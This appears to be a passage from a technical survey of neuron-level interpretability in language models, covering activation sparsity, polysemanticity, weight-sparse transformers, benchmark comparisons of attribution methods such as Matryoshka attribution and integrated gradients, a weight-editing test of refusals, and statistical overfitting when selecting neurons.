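The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs 0.57 times the share of them per token, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons per token. If we fit a power law to these two models, the number needed grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.84. A model with ten times as many neurons as another would then need about seven times as many per token, or about 70% of the smaller model's share.

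Other studies confirm that the share falls as models grow. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models generally keep their performance with a smaller fraction of their activations. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), the share of inactive neurons rose by six percentage points from the smallest to the largest model tested, without any training to encourage it. A penalty on activations raised the inactive share above 90% with little increase in loss.

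The rising number is harder to interpret, because larger models also predict text better. The budget of 2.9% is relative to each model's own loss, so the largest Gemma model has to preserve a better performance than the smallest. Some of its 286,000 neurons may be doing things that the small model can't do at all. Korznikov and colleagues compared models at equal loss instead, using small transformers that allow only K neurons per layer to be active. Over a range of layer widths M, the loss closely followed

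loss = c × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore does not reduce performance if the layer is made about 2.3 times wider. In these models, which were trained on children's stories, a wider layer needs fewer active neurons for the same result. The largest Gemma model might likewise need fewer neurons than the smallest to reach the smallest model's loss, but inneratom-ai did not report that comparison.

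For reading a model's computation neuron by neuron, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total, and 286,000 per token is far too many. This is consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which have to produce only the difference between two verb forms while every other neuron is held at its average. The per-token test sets the other neurons to zero and requires the remaining ones to preserve the model's whole prediction on ordinary text.

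### Whether single neurons are meaningful

A neuron active on very few tokens could still respond to unrelated things, and most researchers expected this because of superposition. Cammarata (2026) argues that they misread the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire.

Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last-layer neurons seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had several specialised ones. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated features together, the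 smallest versions should have mixed them the most.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In a gated neuron, a large activation requires a positive gate, and the other factor then determines the sign. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, strong positive and strong negative activations form two separate clusters, which correspond to different input patterns. A neuron with two unrelated jobs can therefore count as two poles with one main job each. Counting poles makes sense for a single token, where only one sign occurs. It is less suitable for attribution scores averaged over prompts, which mix both signs.

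Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes this to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to new things step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But people can find a link between almost any two concepts once they know what to look for. An audit of these links would be more convincing if raters also judged random pairs, without knowing which pairs were real. Following a neuron through training gives better evidence, because it shows the order in which the neuron acquired its triggers.

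The 90% is a loose figure because it changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models, tools and criteria have changed since, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% independently.

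Tigges and colleagues replaced such judgements with predictions. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each neuron, which another model then used in three tasks. The model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and inserting the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. In the third task, it could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

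The simulation result is the most relevant to attribution because it connects the description to what the neuron does in the model. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text rarely contains near misses. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had the same problem with its neuron for paper titles. Tigges and colleagues also limit their claim to strong activations, where they find neurons have most of their effect, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

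The mixture-of-experts architecture may also contribute to the result. Inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends to those experts. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

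Another objection is that a description might fail on some kinds of input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists several, including jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description also has to work on these inputs, which is harder than working on familiar text. The post sensibly proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

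### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Part of the dispute disappears when a neuron's inputs are considered separately from its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of John the Evangelist. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

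In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results support scoring neurons by their effect on the output, as attribution does, and help explain why labels based on the text that activates a neuron are so often unsatisfactory.

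Making the model get a fact wrong, by contrast, usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented concepts related to the fact. Single neurons can therefore be interpretable even when the fact's representation is not sparse. Removing the top few neurons for a fact may change little, even if each one makes sense, much as Niu and colleagues found when they zeroed knowledge neurons in BERT.

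None of this refutes superposition in general. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse. A model could have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that don't match single neurons. Neurons that really had only one function each would, however, be evidence against superposition, at least within an MLP block.

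The residual stream is much narrower than the MLP blocks taken together. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all add their output vectors to a stream of 4,096 coordinates. With 112 times as many vectors as dimensions, most can't be at right angles to one another, even if each neuron has a single clear function. A neuron in a later layer will therefore pick up a little of the output of many earlier neurons unrelated to its function.

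Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such accidental connections interference weights. These connections link meaningful components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their argument would apply even to a perfect set of features, which would have to share the same narrow stream. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together. Interference makes it risky to infer a circuit from the weights alone. It may also partly explain why the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections for 1,000 neurons.

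Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also still have some appeal, because a single SAE feature could represent a sum of neurons, such as the three that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* needed to identify "social security". This advantage is smaller than it once seemed, since plain neurons matched SAE features in the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that many features of transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP block with sparsely active features, are "neurons in disguise". The extra training gains little when a learned feature matches a neuron, so the case for SAEs and transcoders now depends on the features that don't. Nobody has yet established how much of a model's behaviour depends on those features.

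### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can constrain a model during training so that it has less room to become tangled. Anthropic's researchers listed this as one of the alternatives when they first proposed dictionary learning in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

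With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream and write to only a few. Spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates would use up many of the available weights. The restriction also gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream, as in the first section, would turn zeros in the weight matrices into nonzero numbers. The trained model therefore can't use just any set of axes.

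The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers trained a mask with a straight-through method to find the smallest circuit that still performed well, with everything else fixed at its average. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two MLP neurons and one attention head:

- One neuron in the first MLP block is active on both single and double quotation marks.
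- Another neuron in that block is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
- The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The complete diagram has nine connections. Its components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so examining what else they might do is feasible. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to every coordinate of the stream.

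Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second attention head applies a threshold to that average. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This is strong evidence that the circuit was real, because the researchers used it to predict an error on prompts unlike those used to find it.

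On average, circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models with the same loss. Part of this gap comes from counting connections to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary in a dense model. A dense circuit can therefore contain few neurons and still need many connections. The comparison shows that the sparse models' circuits are easier to trace in full, but not that dense models use 16 times as many neurons.

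*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an interpretation that passed the paper's checks, but this was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m. This result is compatible with Cammarata's claim that dense models have clean neurons, because interference can make the connections between neurons hard to interpret even when the neurons themselves are interpretable.

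In weight-sparse models of a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and easier to understand, but makes the predictions worse. Larger models improve both interpretability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

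They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. Training favours accurate text prediction when a run starts in one model and continues in the other. If this worked at scale, researchers could find a circuit in the sparse model and test the corresponding change in the dense one. The results so far are preliminary, and bridges bring back the problem with SAEs, because researchers again have to study the model's own neurons through a separately trained network.

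## Head-to-head tests of attribution methods

For almost every task, nobody knows which neurons a large model uses, so researchers can't check an attribution method against the correct answer. Instead, they compare how useful the methods' rankings are. Each method ranks the same components on the same prompts. The researchers then keep the top k components, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They repeat this for several values of k, and the best method preserves the behaviour with the fewest components. Because researchers test the components as a group, a method can measure every neuron's individual effect exactly and still do worse than one that accounts for how neurons work together.

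### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a public competition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks: choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the models can't do every task, which leaves 12 combinations of task and model.

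The components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the connections between them. Entrants find circuits on training prompts and tune their methods on validation prompts. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, where the naming task includes names and objects that never appear in the public prompts. All tests use counterfactual ablation.

The main score is the area under the faithfulness curve, called CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio). If a circuit that keeps a share p_i of the components has faithfulness F_i, then

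CPR = Σ (p_{i+1} − p_i) × (F_i + F_{i+1}) / 2

The sum covers ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. A faithfulness above 1 raises a circuit's CPR, so Mueller and colleagues added a second score, CMD, which measures the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. The best CMD is 0. CPR is useful for finding components that promote a behaviour, while CMD is useful for reproducing what the model does, including its tendency to get answers wrong.

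In the first results, integrated gradients (IG) applied to connections did best overall. Patching each connection directly was not always better, although it measures effects that the other methods only estimate. On the naming task, patching did very well in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD in Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.49, compared with 0.02 or lower for IG. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for patching because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that patching tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

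They also tested the methods on a small model trained to implement a particular circuit, so the right answer was known. The score is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best version of IG scored 0.81, while real patching scored only 0.28. A competition later that year produced better entries. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several rankings worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

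### Two weaknesses of CPR

Ranking components at random gives a CPR of about 0.25. Faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the components, then rises to 1 when it contains all of them, so the area under the curve is about 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the components cover half of the scale, while those with 0.1% to 1% cover less than a hundredth of it. CPR therefore mostly measures faithfulness in large circuits, although most people use attribution to find small ones.

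Faithfulness above 1 makes the problem worse. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to a size of 20%, then 3 at 50% and 1 at 100%. The method's CPR is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.45, while a method whose circuits match the model perfectly at every size gets about 1.

Arora and colleagues proposed a second score, compactness, when they introduced Matryoshka attribution in September 2026. Let A_i be the share of prompts on which a circuit with k_i components gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer. Then

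compactness = Σ (log k_{i+1} − log k_i) × (A_i + A_{i+1}) / 2, divided by (log k_n − log k_1)

A share can't exceed 1, so a very strong preference on some prompts can't offset wrong answers on others. The logarithm gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the step from 10% to 100%. On the benchmark's ten sizes, a random order scores about 0.05, a perfect one scores 1, and the method in the example above scores 0.17. The drawback is that compactness counts a circuit that barely favours the right answer as much as one that favours it as strongly as the full model does.

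### Results for attention heads and MLP blocks

Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka attribution with most of the methods from the earlier sections and with AttnLRP, a relative of RelP that propagates credit back through the attention weights to the queries and keys. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations on validation data. It also gives the number of passes each method needs per task, counting forward passes for patching and backward passes for the rest.

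| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |
| Annealed sigmoid mask | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| Hard concrete mask | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100 to 1,000 |
| IG with ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Patching counterfactual values into the original run | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000 to 144,000 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100 to 1,000 |
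| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Patching original values into the counterfactual run | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000 to 144,000 |

On the public test set, Matryoshka attribution also had the highest CPR of any method in the table on all 12 combinations. Its lead over IG in compactness is negligible. Real patching took more than 100 times as many passes as Matryoshka attribution and produced worse rankings. The result of real patching also depends heavily on the direction of patching. Restoring one component at a time in the counterfactual run was almost useless, probably because a single restored component can do little while all the others still carry the wrong information.

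This comparison puts the older masks at a disadvantage because each was trained for one level of sparsity. When Arora and colleagues trained masks at many levels and picked the best one for each circuit size, Matryoshka attribution's average CPR lead over both types of older mask shrank to 0.21, and hard concrete masks did better on two of the 12 combinations.

Weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks very differently. Patching, AttnLRP and the masks broadly agreed with Matryoshka attribution on both. This fits the earlier finding that gradients poorly estimate the effect of replacing a whole MLP output, so attribution patching's low score in this table is little evidence of how well it ranks single neurons.

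### The leaderboard

On the benchmark's official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the secret test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Both scores are for circuits made of connections rather than neurons. The result matters because Arora and colleagues tuned the baselines themselves in their own comparison. They put considerable effort into it, but a method's inventors usually know best how to get good results from it. On the leaderboard, other teams submit their own methods, and nobody can tune on the test data.

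However, the leaderboard can't correct for the weaknesses of CPR. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. CMD is at least CPR minus 1, so these circuits have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, while random circuits of connections score around 0.7. On validation data, Matryoshka attribution's circuits of connections had a CPR of 6.59, against 1.56 for IG, but their compactness was only 0.83, against 0.93 for IG.

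The exaggerated preference comes from the training objective. Matryoshka attribution normally maximises the logit difference at randomly chosen circuit sizes, which is close to maximising CPR. Arora and colleagues also trained it to match the full model's output, using the KL divergence. In a test on ten tasks with heads and MLP blocks, this lowered CPR from 1.67 to 0.98 and left compactness unchanged at 0.52. The method can therefore be used to reproduce the model's behaviour by changing the objective, but it then loses most of its lead on the leaderboard.

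### Results for single neurons

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark to MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, counting each neuron separately at each token position. They used the four kinds of agreement sentence from the section on circuits and the four arithmetic tasks of Feucht and colleagues. Each method had a budget of up to 5,000 backward passes per task. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

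| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution, uniform budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Annealed sigmoid mask | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka attribution, log-uniform budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Hard concrete mask | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The two scores rank the methods very differently. IG has the lowest CPR apart from the random order, but its compactness equals or exceeds that of standard Matryoshka attribution on all eight tasks. Matryoshka attribution does slightly better than IG on compactness if training uses small budgets more often (the log-uniform schedule), though IG is still better on addition. Thousands of training steps therefore bring little or no improvement over IG for finding small circuits.

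A version of Matryoshka attribution without learning helps explain why. In theory its scores should be close to those of IG, and they were, with a CPR of 1.51 and a compactness of 0.60. Training with uniform budgets quadrupled CPR and slightly lowered compactness. Training therefore mostly improved the ranking for large circuits, including which neurons to leave out because they oppose the answer.

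Attribution patching does much better here than it did on whole components, as expected if its main problem was the size of the change. It matches IG on CPR. On compactness, it comes fairly close to IG for agreement (0.59 to 0.63 against 0.66 to 0.69) but falls well behind on the arithmetic tasks (0.27 to 0.38 against 0.49 to 0.55).

Feucht and colleagues found the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 by a different method, so these neurons provide a check that depends on neither score. Matryoshka attribution ranked them very highly, at least as highly as IG did, as long as it used plain gradient descent or a large ε in Adam. The two older mask methods found them no more often than chance, even though one of these methods had the second-highest CPR in the table. A method with a high CPR can therefore still miss neurons that are known to matter.

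The comparison omits actual patching of single neurons, which would take too many passes, and RelP, which gave smaller circuits than IG in the earlier tests on agreement. The ranking of the gradient methods also depends on the type of ablation. When Arora and colleagues replaced counterfactual ablation with zero ablation, AttnLRP did much better than a version of IG that samples random points on the path. Results under counterfactual ablation are therefore unreliable for choosing a method when researchers plan to switch neurons off completely.

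### Cheap scores for searching millions of prompts

Shilov and colleagues had to score every neuron on ten million prompts to find neuron communities, a search too large even for IG, so they compared eight scores that need at most one backward pass. They ran the whole search on one million prompts with each score and measured coverage, the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one community passed all their ablation tests.

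| Score for each neuron | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
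| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The shuffled communities from the previous section covered 2.91%, slightly more than any score without a gradient. They still consisted of neurons that the best score had picked out, so this doesn't show that activations are worse than guessing. It does confirm, on ordinary text and at a much larger scale, the earlier result that the most active neurons are seldom the ones that matter most for a prediction. The gradient provides most of the useful information, and multiplying it by the activation increases coverage by more than half.

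Coverage measures the whole search, including the clustering, so the earlier check against the known arithmetic neurons in layer 18 is a more direct test of the best score. The top 40 neurons by that score included 61% of the known neurons for addition, 77% for hours, 81% for months and 93% for weekdays. Forty random neurons would include about 0.3%. A single backward pass per prompt therefore finds most of these neurons.

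### A test that edits the model

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested rankings by permanently setting the selected rows of the model's weight matrices to zero. They call each row a "neuron", in attention as well as MLP blocks. In a gated MLP block, zeroing row j of W_gate or W_up makes h_j zero on every input, which switches off a neuron in the strict sense. Rows of the other matrices correspond to other units.

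To test which rows a model can do without, they zeroed the lowest-scoring 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity. Lower perplexity means a better ranking. They also recomputed each ranking from 8 texts instead of 128 and measured the correlation between the two versions. "LRP" here means AttnLRP, and the consensus averages the ranks from LRP and IG. Wanda is a pruning score that multiplies the size of weights by the typical size of their inputs.

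| Method | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 66 | 0.945 |
| IG | 98 | 0.965 |
| LRP | 830 | 0.913 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 0.9998 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst. A ranking that barely changes with new data may only reflect a fixed property of the model, such as which rows usually have large outputs, so reproducibility can't replace an ablation test.

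In the second test, the researchers tried to make the model refuse harmful requests by zeroing selected rows. To score each row, they measured how much it pushed the model towards complying with a harmful request, then subtracted the same measure for a matched harmless request and a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. They zeroed the rows with the highest scores. If the method had found the right rows, the edited model should refuse more harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

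In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edits based on LRP, IG and their consensus raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Across all five types of harm, zeroing random rows gave refusal rates of 5% to 38%. Zeroing rows with a high mean activation lowered the refusal rate, for example from 49% to 12% on hate.

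The comparison with mean activation is not quite fair, because mean activation ignored the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Ranking rows by how much their activations differ between the two kinds of request would have been a closer match. The test shows that a contrastive attribution score works, but not how much of its success comes from attribution rather than the contrast.

Eswar and colleagues used a stronger control for LRP. They zeroed as many rows in each layer as LRP had selected there, but chose the rows at random. Refusals of requests involving hate averaged 27% with random rows, compared with 81% with LRP's rows. For requests involving crime, the rates were 26% and 93%. The effect therefore depended on which rows LRP selected, not only on how many were in each layer.

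LRP and IG both succeeded, but they selected largely different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both. IG did better in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but neither method was consistently better on Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B. Many different edits can evidently produce refusals, so success in this test shows that editing a set of rows is enough to produce refusals, but not that the original model's refusals depend on those rows.

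The edits were also less specific than the results on matched prompts suggested. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the edits for hate and crime. A ranking can therefore pass the main test and still include rows that the model needs for other tasks.

### Choosing a method

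The best method depends on how many neurons and prompts a study must cover, how large a circuit it needs, and whether the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour or only promote the right answer. The table lists the compute required for one prompt unless noted otherwise.

| Method | Needs | Cost | Misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | Activations only | One forward pass | Whether a neuron affects the answer | To discard neurons that are almost inactive |
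| Patching one neuron at a time | A replacement value, usually from a counterfactual prompt | One run per neuron and position | Redundant neurons | To check a short list |
| Activation × gradient (attribution patching) | An output measure and a baseline of zero or a counterfactual prompt | One backward pass | Redundant neurons and some effects of large changes | To search millions of prompts |
| IG | An output measure and a path from a baseline | About ten backward passes | Interactions that appear only when some neurons are ablated and others kept | To find small circuits without training |
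| RelP and AttnLRP | A rule for each type of operation in the model | One backward pass | Effects through attention weights (RelP only) | To find small circuits when IG takes too much compute |
| Older masks | A training objective, a sparsity penalty and careful tuning | Thousands of backward passes per task and sparsity level | Redundant neurons and often the best small circuits | When the circuit must meet extra requirements, such as leaving other tasks intact |
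| Matryoshka attribution | A training objective, many prompt pairs and a suitable learning rate | About 500 backward passes per task for heads and MLP blocks, 5,000 for neurons | The order of interchangeable neurons | To get one ranking for circuits of every size |

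## Overfitting: neurons that fit the examples and not the behaviour

Every attribution method ranks neurons on a particular set of prompts, and a neuron may rank highly because of those prompts rather than the behaviour. The risk is large because a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, while studies of single tasks often use a few hundred prompts or fewer. Some neurons can rank highly by chance. Others can do so because they respond to the wording of a template, because the model guessed some answers correctly, or because the dataset shows only one of the things they respond to. A test that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

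### Chance finds

Suppose a researcher has N pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and ranks neurons by the average difference in activation between the two. Suppose also that none of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has anything to do with grammatical number. If the differences are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ, each neuron's average has a standard error of

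σ / √N

The average for any one neuron is rarely more than two standard errors from zero. But the largest of 458,752 averages is typically about 4.7 standard errors above zero (or about 4.85 from zero, if we count differences of either sign). The table compares this largest average with that of a relevant neuron whose true average difference is 1σ.

| Pairs of prompts | Largest average among irrelevant neurons | Chance that the relevant neuron beats it |
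|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7σ | 3% |
| 30 | 0.86σ | 78% |
| 300 | 0.27σ | almost 100% |

Adding prompts helps much more than reducing the number of candidates. Counting each neuron separately at six token positions gives six times as many candidates, but raises the 4.7 only to about 5. Real neurons also don't fully match this calculation's assumptions. Many have correlated activations, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but rare, very large activations can produce bigger chance differences when there are few pairs. Dividing each average by the neuron's own estimated standard error doesn't solve the problem, because with eight pairs some neurons happen to vary very little, and the largest ratio is typically about 13.

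In a well-known example of this mistake from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They deliberately used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activations correlated at the usual 5% significance level with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove such weak correlations.

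A probe on the same activations also performed better than chance. A correction doesn't fix this, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a randomised network, as well as with chance.

### How a small budget helps and hurts

Limiting the number of neurons reduces overfitting, because a circuit of 100 neurons can fit fewer peculiarities of the prompts than a circuit with no size limit. But there are about 10^408 possible sets of 100 neurons from 458,752, and some of these sets may work well on the prompts by luck.

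A standard result in statistics puts both effects on one scale. Suppose a researcher chooses the best of H possible circuits, judged by the share of N independent prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer. With a probability of at least 95%, that share will be no more than ε lower on new prompts if

N ≥ (ln H + ln 20) / (2ε²)

For a maximum drop of ten percentage points, ε is 0.1, and the required numbers are:

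| What the researcher chooses | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the circuit is already fixed | 150 |
| The best single neuron | 800 |
| The best 10 neurons | 5,900 |
| The best 100 neurons | 47,000 |
| The best set of any size | 16 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real searches can succeed with far fewer prompts. The first row shows that once the list of neurons is final, 150 held-out prompts are enough to test it, however many candidates the search considered. A researcher who tries several settings on the held-out prompts and reports the best one is selecting again, which requires modestly more prompts. With 11 settings, the requirement rises from 150 to 270.

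The neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B passed this kind of test, with coverage of about 10% on both the original prompts and new ones. Shilov and colleagues had used the held-out prompts to choose six of 14 clustering resolutions, but a search on the training prompts alone selected the same six. However, both sets of prompts came from the same mix of sources, so the similar coverage does not show how well the communities would cover other kinds of text. The researchers also found that the communities depend on the data used to find them.

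### Templates and surface cues

Testing on held-out prompts does not show that a neuron responds to a surface cue if those prompts contain the same cue. Suppose every plural noun in an agreement template ends in "s". A neuron that detects this ending would pass a test on new nouns from the same template but fail on "The children". Llama-3.1-8B may well have such neurons, since Shilov and colleagues found a group of nine in its first seven layers that detects the plural ending. When they removed the group, the model behaved as if the preceding word were singular.

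Two questions help to separate a behaviour from a template: whether the neurons matter only where the behaviour occurs, and whether they matter in most places where it occurs. The "an" neurons largely meet the first condition, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed its tests ended in "an". Checking the second requires prompts chosen without looking at the neurons. The earlier test used 8,000 such prompts ending in "an", and removing the six neurons distorted the prediction on most of them.

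The second question is much harder for most behaviours. "Prompts that call for factual recall" is a less precise category than "prompts that end in an", so somebody has to inspect the prompts by hand. A gap can also go unnoticed. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, for example, passed several tests on new sentences but largely failed when an adverb came before the verb.

### Lucky answers

A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. If it guesses "B" and B is correct, neurons that merely promote the letter B get credit for knowledge. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called NeuronLLM to try to remove this effect.

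1. Make three versions of each question, with the same wording but the options in a different order.
2. Score every MLP neuron on each version with 16-step integrated gradients. The output measure is the probability of the right letter, compared only with the other three letters.
3. Add up the three scores. If the right answer moves to a different letter each time, a neuron that always promotes B helps on at most one version and does harm on the others.
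4. Repeat for five questions. Discard neurons that strongly support the right answer on one question and strongly oppose it on another, then add up the remaining scores.

The 100 highest-scoring neurons are "good" neurons that support the task, and the 100 lowest-scoring are "bad" neurons that inhibit it. Li and colleagues count a question as understood only if the model answers at least two of its three versions correctly. A model that guessed independently on each version would do this 16% of the time.

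"Finding Sparse Salient Neurons in Large Language Models by Neuron Attribution" tested the neurons on 100 questions for each of four tasks: classifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. The intervention changed 100 neurons at a time in Llama 2 7B, setting the activations of good neurons to zero and doubling those of bad ones. On average, accuracy fell by 51% and the number of understood questions by 67% relative to the intact model. The best existing method produced drops of 35% and 39%, and changing random neurons had no comparable effect. Doubling the good neurons' activations and setting the bad ones' to zero, which should help the model, raised accuracy by 17%.

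Neurons found with five questions therefore influenced answers to many others, which is good evidence against chance selection. The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues tried mixtures from all good to all bad neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best result, whereas the existing methods identified only good neurons. When they extended the best existing method in the same way, its effect on accuracy in Llama 2 7B rose from 35% to 40%. Because the mixtures included all-good and all-bad sets, the best mixture could hardly do worse than either type alone. But some gains are probably too large for this to explain. On classifying names in Baichuan 2 7B, accuracy fell by 64% with a mixture, compared with 34% for good neurons and 24% for bad ones.

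No experiment compares the method with and without shuffling, so the number of lucky neurons it removed is also unknown. Shuffling would not expose a neuron that responds to a telltale word, because it leaves the wording of the question unchanged. Rewording the questions would test for such neurons.

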